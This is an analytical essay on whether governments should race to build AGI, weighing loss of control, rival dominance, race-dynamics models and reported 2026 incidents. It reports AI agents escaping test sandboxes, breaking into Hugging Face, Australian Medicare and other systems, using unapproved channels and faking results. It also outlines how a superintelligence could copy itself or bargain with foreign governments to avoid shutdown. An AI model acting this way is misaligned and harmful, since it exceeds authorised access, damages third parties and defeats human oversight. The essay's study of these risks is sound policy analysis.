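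The claim that a government can recover is largely right for accidents that people can contain and for shortfalls that don't let the rival reach AGI first. If the rival does get there first, the government might not have the decade that Britain had to start again.

### If AGI is further away than expected

A government can also lose by racing towards AGI decades too early, though it might not waste all the money it spends. Japan's Fifth Generation project trained hundreds and possibly thousands of engineers, according to the article Watkins reproduces, and a failed AGI programme would also train skilled people.

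The greater danger is that the programme provokes a rival into a race it hadn't begun. Japan's project had this effect on the United States. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department, partly in response to Japan, began a programme to develop intelligent machines, including self-driving tanks. The department spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993 and didn't get the machine intelligence it had hoped for either.

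The Americans may have misread Japan's aims. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project's main purpose was basic research to benefit the international community, and that making Japanese industry more competitive was never its goal. This could be an excuse for disappointing results, but a report Shapiro wrote around the start of the project, and quoted in 1992, already mentioned plans to share its results internationally. The report also mentioned the hope of raising Japan's prestige, so American officials weren't wrong to see some rivalry in the project.

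An American crash programme could affect China in the same way. Beijing doesn't yet seem to be running a national race to AGI, and the programme could give it a reason to start one. If AGI then turned out to be 30 years away, the United States would have created a better-prepared competitor without getting AGI.

In the worked example, if C is 2 and AGI is near, racing improves the government's score by 0.41. Suppose the chance that AGI is near is only one in four, and that racing lowers the score by m if AGI is distant. Racing is then worthwhile only if 0.25 × 0.41 is greater than 0.75 × m, so m must be below about 0.14. If the chance is one in ten, m must be below about 0.05.

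Wasted money alone might not do that much harm, but provoking a rival could. Suppose the early race eventually makes the government 10 percentage points less likely to achieve a safe success and its rival 10 points more likely to succeed. That lowers the expected value by 0.2, because those 10 points move from an outcome worth +1 to one worth −1. With a one in four chance that AGI is near, this loss would be enough to make racing a mistake, even though C is low.

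Britain made the opposite mistake by cutting research back to a few universities. It lost most of a decade as a result, even though Lighthill was right that the largest benefits were at least 25 years away. The neural networks behind today's AI became commercially important only in the 2010s. A government unsure when AGI will arrive could instead keep its researchers employed and speed up if AGI began to look close. This works only if the signs appear early enough to act on, which someone who expects an intelligence explosion to settle the race within months will doubt.

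## Why would a loss of control not stay within one country?

Engineers could clean up Three Mile Island because the molten fuel stayed inside one building. The main objection to racing is that nothing comparable would contain a loss of control over advanced AI. If AI systems worked against their operators and nobody could stop them, the harm could reach people in every country, including those whose governments had not joined the race. Everyone would share the loss, as step 1 of the argument claims, but it would be beyond repair.

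### How the harm would travel

An AI system is a large file of numbers and the code that runs it, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do today, to avoid being shut down, which would defeat almost any aim it had. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests it could offer its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would be protecting its copy from the country that built the original.

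A copy also needs somewhere to run. Cloud companies rent out computing power in dozens of countries, and a customer in one country can use machines in another. An American court can order a data centre in Virginia to switch off a server, but it cannot do the same in Malaysia. For now, the need for hardware offers some protection. The largest models need many advanced chips working together, and the few companies that own enough of them would probably notice an unauthorised copy. Rendall and colleagues expect this protection to weaken in the long run, as better algorithms let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

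Shared infrastructure can carry harm abroad even if the AI stays where it is. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine by releasing a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. The program couldn't plan or adapt, but it still spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

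Pathogens can cross borders without a computer network. Some analysts fear that AI could help people invent new biological weapons, and an AI that had escaped control might persuade or pay someone to make one. COVID-19 had reached 114 countries by 11 March 2020, about ten weeks after China reported the first cases.

Some countries would suffer less than others. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its border, and a state with a closed internet might be slower to lose control of its own networks. But a government that cut itself off in the hope of surviving would lose the trade and connections that made its AI industry valuable.

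### Coming first doesn't stop whoever comes second

Harm can also cross the border in the other direction. A government that wins the race avoids a rival's success, but it is still in danger if the rival loses control of its own AI. If a Chinese laboratory lost control, Americans would be in danger even if the United States had built AGI safely a year earlier.

There may also be more than one rival, and the least cautious team could determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten teams built AGI and each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

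The worked example ignores this because it ends when one country reaches AGI. Suppose that if the government comes first, its rival still builds AGI later and has a 10% chance of losing control of it, but that a rival who came first would allow no second programme. The threshold for C then falls from 10.2 to about 6.7, because some of the government's victories still end in disaster. If the later risk is 10% whoever wins, the threshold stays at 10.2, because the extra danger reduces the value of both countries' victories in the same proportion.

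A winner could try to use its lead to prevent the second attempt. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would spend part of its lead on safety and then, from a position of strength, oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China doesn't start a preventive war while it is losing, and then either gives in to American pressure or is weak enough for the United States to disarm it without unacceptable losses. A winner might instead rely on its own AI for defence. That would work against some accidents, but nobody knows whether a defender's AI could reliably stop an engineered disease or another AI of similar strength.

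### An AI strong enough to win a war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more basic objection. They argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because the assumption that makes a rival's success frightening also makes failure at home much worse.

People who urge racing fear a rival's superintelligence because they think it would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every state without one. To provide that advantage, the AI would have to be able to defeat a great power's armed forces and prevent nuclear retaliation. If an AI that could do this acted against its makers, they would have little hope of stopping it by force. The capabilities that would make a rival's success lasting would therefore also make one's own failure harder to recover from.

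Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if superintelligence brings military dominance. It is worse because the escaped system would be stronger than any army. It is more likely because of how fast AI would have to improve. To dominate, a system would have to beat today's armies, the other advanced AI systems of its day, and any coalition that formed against it. A country could probably get that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, and control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a far more capable successor.

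This creates a problem for officials who want to score a rival's success as a catastrophe and a failure at home as a setback. If R is the harm from a rival's success, the threshold in the worked example is:

C = 4.6 + 5.6R

Raising R from 1 to 3 lifts the threshold from 10.2 to 21.4, because each extra point of harm from a rival's success offsets 5.6 extra points of harm from losing control. But an official who raises R because AI will be able to win wars has to reconsider C as well. If the official had put C at 5 for an AI that could only win markets and now puts it at 50, racing changes from the better choice to the worse one, because 50 is above the new threshold of 21.4.

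The argument that a loss of control would be severe is stronger than the argument that it is likely. An AI that could defeat a foreign army might still be unable to escape from its makers, who, unlike an enemy, can test copies of it, watch it work, and refuse to connect it to weapons or the internet. An AI might design a nearly perfect missile shield without controlling any missiles. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that such a system's military value comes largely from its ability to act by itself, so a government that wanted the advantage would have to give up some of these precautions.

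An AI that could escape might not try to. Its makers would be safe if they had given it the right goals, but they would have to do so before it became too strong to correct. The objection therefore gives a good reason to think such a failure would be irreversible, but a weaker reason to think it would happen.

It also doesn't settle whether to race, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American officials consider domination by China as bad as a loss of control, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

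Whether the United States should go ahead depends heavily on how China's 20% divides between keeping control and losing it. If China would certainly keep control, the United States should stop once losing control is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination. If China would lose control half the time, the risk of losing control is 10% whether or not the United States goes ahead, but going ahead avoids a 10% risk of Chinese domination. The United States should then go ahead however bad losing control would be. A careless rival is therefore a reason to race, provided that winning would stop the rival from building its own system later. Katzke and Futerman see mutual restraint as an alternative that both countries should prefer if they share these fears.

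### Could a weaker AI make a lead permanent?

Someone who favours racing could answer that a country doesn't need an unbeatable AI to stay ahead. In some runs of Sytsma's model, a leader pulls away through economic growth, without an intelligence explosion. Millions of AI systems, each about as able as a good engineer, could make a country enormously rich, and people could still switch off any one of them.

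This reply is serious because it separates the power of the state from the power of the AI. The country would own the money, factories and weapons, and an AI that misbehaved would have none of them. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could gain from using AGI throughout its economy, but they doubt that gradual growth would end in military dominance. Countries falling behind would see the threat and could spy on the leader or attack it before it became dominant. Gradual improvements also tend to leak across borders, so a country can stay competitive without the best system.

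Such leads were also rare in Sytsma's simulations, and a follower could nearly always prevent them by firmly cutting off the leader's hardware supply. Even if a leader gained such a lead, nuclear weapons would protect some followers from conquest. So the reply mostly avoids the consistency objection, because the lead it describes is less likely to last, or less harmful if it does. An official who relies on this reply can keep C low, but would struggle to justify setting the harm from a rival's success at 3.

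It may also be too optimistic about control. A million systems working together can do things that no single one could, and engineers who have tested one may not know how the group will behave. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all depended on AI might also find that turning it off would do too much damage.

### The breaches of 2026

Several AI systems broke out of their developers' limits in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, an American company, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, while OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,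 reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unapproved channel that week.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July didn't realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company failed to act on. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

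In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in June when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent saw totals and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

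OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in total. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed.

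| Who was affected | When the breach began | When the developer noticed | When those affected knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (United States) | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July, from their own monitoring | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model |
| Medicare statistics portal (Australia) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | The agent kept no access, and officials took the portal offline on 15 September |
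| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the Australian dates, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates for Anthropic. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports a similar case at Google in May, when a Gemini model got onto the open internet and broke into three companies' systems.

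These cases are among 44 that the research organisation METR has documented, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total will probably grow, because in October OpenAI was still using about 7,000 processors to search its records for more incidents.

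### Did borders make any difference?

The Medicare breach crossed a border even though nobody at OpenAI had chosen Australia as a target. The agent went to an Australian server because it was looking for Australian statistics. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The harm was small, but an American company had exposed people abroad to its safety failures.

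The border mattered more after the breach, when Australia needed to be told. Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, through an email to a public inbox for security tips, and its prime minister's office heard eight days after that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that without the email Australia might never have found out. Australia is an American ally, and an American company might be much slower to admit that its AI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's systems. A Chinese laboratory would have the same reason to keep quiet about an accident in the United States.

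A government that did notice such a breach might not know what caused it. In November 2026, technical faults disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible, though he said he was 98% certain the incidents weren't cyberattacks. If officials can suspect AI when the cause is a new router, they could also mistake a foreign laboratory's accident for a deliberate attack.

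The breaches are much weaker evidence about whether a loss of control would be irreversible. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called them "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He noted that the agents in the July attack had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term in a similarly broad way, for situations in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. Under the stricter definition, which requires that people can never regain control, the 2026 breaches were contained accidents.

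People stopped the July agents fairly easily once they knew about them, because the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The Medicare agent had already left before anyone noticed it. Neither case tested whether people could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere and was trying to survive, so they don't show that shutdown will always work or that it is about to fail.

In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world might recover even from that, since it has survived recessions that cost more, and people could rebuild computers from clean copies if they had enough time and working communications. But the clean-up would need help from almost every government, including rivals in the race.

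### How likely do experts think it is?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still relied on a late-2023 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues. The survey invited researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group was asked a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcome resulting from an inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%.

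Those two answers are inconsistent, since one cause of a disaster can't be more likely than the disaster from all causes combined. The wording of the question evidently had a strong effect on the answers, and the figures are closer to expressions of worry than to measurements. The survey also found that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but this isn't an estimate of catastrophe, because an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

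A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, exchange arguments for several months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

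All these people answered before AI agents had broken into real companies, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100. Still, a government can see how much its decision depends on whose estimate it believes. In the worked example, racing raised the risk of losing control by a third, from 15% to 20%. In the table, each estimate is the risk if the government races, and that risk is again a third higher than if it doesn't.

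| Source of the estimate | Risk if the government races | Risk if it holds back | Racing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, asked about inability to control AI | 10% | 7.5% | C is below about 22 |
| AI researchers, asked about AI in general | 5% | 3.75% | C is below about 46 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 2.25% | C is below about 78 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.285% | C is below about 630 |

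An official who agrees with the superforecasters can therefore fear loss of control a great deal and still race. But if C stands for the end of humanity, it may well be above 630. On any of these estimates, an official who thought extinction was a thousand times as bad as winning would be good should hold back, if racing does add a third to the risk.

### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics doubt that AI will ever become powerful enough to escape human control. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that bottlenecks would slow even a very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues count his paper among the strongest against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Fearon adds that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond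 what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being unlikely. For example, people died of viruses before modern medicine, when viruses were hard to conceive of.

Other sceptics think that powerful AI would be fairly easy to live with. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested that a superintelligence might come to hold the values people would have if they were impartial and ideally rational. His suggestion depends on the disputed idea that sufficiently intelligent beings agree about morality, and even an AI that knew what was right might not do it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

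The July breach was a fairly hard test of those methods, and the results were mixed. Monitoring caught the agents, and the tests stopped, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and about eight weeks after a team at OpenAI had first seen them go online without permission. The methods could work better at a better-run company and worse at one in a hurry.

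The two kinds of scepticism have opposite effects on the case for racing. If Thorstad and Fearon are right that AI will run into bottlenecks, loss of control is less likely, which weakens the objection to step 1, but a rival's permanent dominance is also less likely, which weakens step 2. Racing looks best to someone who expects AI to become strong enough to overpower a great power and to stay obedient, whether China or America controls it.

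## Does racing make a shared disaster more likely?

In the table of expert estimates, racing was assumed to add a third to the risk of losing control. The decision to race depends heavily on that proportion, which nobody has measured. Several models show how a race could affect how careful developers are, and the events of 2026 give some idea of whether a leading country would use its lead to be careful.

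### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.

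The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. Each team receives:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 - e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. When µ is large, the most capable team is usually well ahead, so nobody gains much by cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by taking more risk.

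Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance, at:

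s = µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) models a race to build AI in which each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. Safety runs from 0, where the winner's AI is certain to cause a disaster, to 1, where it is certain not to. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), or complete safety if that is above 1. Here n is the number of teams, µ is how widely their capabilities can vary, and e is their enmity, which is 1 when a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the modelled race ends in disaster half the time. A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety.

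If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.3. Winning at 0.3 is worth 0.3 to the second team, and letting the leader win at 0.6 is worth the same, since 0.6 × (1 - 0.5) = 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.6, the second team would do better by undercutting it.

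Applying the formulas to five races gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Knowing about rivals' capability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own, as the last row shows. Adding teams also usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and five teams are rarely all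 weak.

These results assume that any team willing to go slowly enough can build a completely safe AI, so all the danger in the model comes from the race. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a team could take every precaution available and still fail, and racing would explain less of the risk.

Setting e to 2 ÷ (1 + C) puts the model on the same scale as the worked example. This makes e 1 when C is 1, 0.5 when C is 3, and 0.1 when C is 19. In a two-team race with µ at 2 and everything known, the risk of disaster at these three values is 42%, 23% and about 5%. Teams that fear loss of control more take more care, so racing adds less risk. Expected harm still rises, from about 0.4 to 0.9, because the harm from a disaster grows faster than its probability falls.

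This should partly reassure people who favour racing, but only if the officials in charge agree that C is high. Officials who dismiss the risk of losing control will act as if C were low and won't take the extra care.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, firms shift resources towards speed as the number of competitors grows. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom, even if the industry's total resources do not increase.

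The three economists also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth -8 to every firm, and hurrying has raised the risk of doom to 60%. The winner's expected value is 0.4 × 10 - 0.6 × 8 = -0.8. A firm that loses to an equally hurried rival has an expected value of -0.6 × 8 = -4.8, so every firm still wants to win.

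Wioletta Dziuda explained the reasoning in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, her university's policy school. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it stayed in the market, so the firm might as well stay and hope to win. Tan's two states reason the same way, although they are deciding when to deploy a system, while these firms are deciding how to build one.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but it makes AGI more dangerous once the number of firms passes the critical size. A national programme that merged several American companies could therefore reduce the danger, and UChicago Harris reports that a public project built for safety might also make private competitors more cautious. In 2024, however, the US-China Commission asked for a programme to race to AGI.

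According to the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should also slow its rivals. If governments respond in the same way, racing does harm both by making the government's own AI less safe and by speeding up the other side.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each have a business to protect and compete for a prize. When one of N labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than N × (N - 2) times one lab's business. Otherwise they speed up. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times one business, while with two, any prize is enough. The contest between the United States and China is closer to the two-lab case, which is mildly encouraging because one side's slowing could lead the other to slow, but both countries also contain several competing companies.

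### How much could one side's restraint achieve?

Gan also estimates how much extra time would reduce the risk. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to maximise the labs' total payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the limit could add at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

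The 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real danger. The comparison is more useful than the figure itself, but it shows what happens when every lab slows down, which a government deciding alone can't count on.

In Gan's model, each of the three labs produces a third of the danger when all move at the same pace. If one lab adopted the slower, 30-month pace and the others didn't react, the risk would fall from 75% to only about 68%. Gan finds that rivals partly slow down when one lab holds back a lot, so the risk in his model would fall somewhat further.

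That drop corresponds to about 18% less cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. The same reduction would lower the 20% risk in the worked example to 16.7%, and the government should then race if C is below about 15, up from 10.2. One side's restraint may therefore reduce the risk by less than the original example assumed, but still by too much for a government to ignore.

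Delay helps in Gan's model because safety researchers use the extra time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But slowing down also means living longer with dangerous systems that already exist, so if researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would make matters worse. Gan chose the rate of learning to fit the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the model doesn't show how much real researchers would learn. If researchers can learn little until they have more capable systems to study, delay would help less.

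There is better evidence that competition shortens testing. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, writes that AI companies typically reported giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

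Given the shorter testing, racing probably makes a catastrophe more likely, but we can't tell by how much.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner replies that a country can race first and be careful later. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion by devoting more work to making AI safe.

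The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports, up to a point, the argument that a larger lead makes the leader safer. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so doubling the lead doubles safety, up to the maximum. But the lead in the model comes from skill, and a team that gets ahead by skipping safety work has already given up some of the safety it hoped to gain. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for protecting a lead through security against theft, or widening it through export controls on chips, than for gaining one by testing less.

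A second argument for racing is that a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first. Suppose that in a race, an American AGI would have a 10% chance of escaping control and a Chinese one a 30% chance. If each country is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20%. If the United States holds back, the risk from its own AGI falls to 5%, but its chance of being first falls to 20%. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%, so holding back makes disaster more likely.

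That result depends on China staying just as careless if the United States slows down. If China instead cut its risk from 30% to 20%, the overall risk would be 17%, and slowing down would be safer than racing. The result also depends on China being much less careful than the United States. If both countries would have a 20% risk in a race, and the United States could halve its own by slowing down, the overall risk would fall from 20% to 18% even if China's risk stayed the same.

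The careful-leader argument also requires the leader to stay careful under pressure. The company policies Brundage describes suggest that even developers who say they care about safety plan to adjust to their competitors. A government that has raced because it believes losing would be permanent will find it hardest to slow down when it thinks it is close to winning.

### What American leaders did in 2026

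OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in its September post, "Path to Astra", that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

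The companies themselves decided when to end the August pauses. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and uses that gave those models access to tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would restart training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

The pauses are good evidence that companies in a race will sometimes stop for safety. But they came after accidents, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. In Gan's scenario, cutting the risk from 75% to 47% required every lab to slow down enough to add 12 months. The companies also didn't have to decide whether to stop when stopping meant losing to China.

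*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

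Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect established companies and their profits.

Amodei's proposal requires the United States to stay ahead of China, which limits how long the delay can be. Suppose the American lead is four months, which is about how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones on average. In Gan's scenario, if every lab slowed enough to add four months, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly two-thirds. That reduction is worth having, but the delay would use up the whole lead.

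Trump answered the next day that whoever won AI would win. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

The audits could help if they made companies do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk from 75% to about 54%. But the labs also respond by taking computing power away from their customers and raising the share they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 75%, which speeds up the race and offsets part of the safety gain.

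Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. A later president might be more concerned. The government would have to decide when America was far enough ahead, but so far the companies have done more to slow down than it has.

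### Would a faster race be a clearer one?

In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that moving quickly could make the world safer. She thinks the main danger lies in the years before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear forces helped produce crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for such uncertainty to cause a crisis, and AGI itself might help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

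Her argument concerns war more than loss of control. It also assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and how much computing power they use, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy and make the dangers harder to discuss in public.

Racing can also make each year before AGI more dangerous. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, with a 0.5% chance of war each year. The total risk of war is about 10%. If racing halves the wait but doubles the yearly risk, the total is still about 10%. In this example, Kreps's proposal lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles.

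Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safer, but their teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. In *Racing to Ruin*, where transparency can help, each of two firms can watch for the other to stop and then respond. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

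Knowing that a rival has stopped can therefore make a race safer, even though knowing that it is catching up can make the race more dangerous. Faster detection isn't always better either, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a delay before new capabilities become visible makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Kreps makes a good case for openness but a much weaker one for speed.

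### A war over who gets there first

War is the other disaster a race could bring on both sides. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to fight while it still can, and Rendall and colleagues note that states with this fear have started preventive wars before. AI could make states more likely to enter such a war through miscalculation. They can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A hidden cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge.

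A race could lead states that are falling behind to let AI launch their nuclear weapons, for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is an early precedent for automating the decision to launch. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage could prevent anyone from seeking dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the project's data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

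This form of deterrence is harder than the nuclear kind. A country can promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to stop an AI project before the project succeeds. It therefore has to notice the project in time, know what to attack, and do enough damage. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and a company could repair or replace what it lost. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it, which makes a threat to retaliate less credible.

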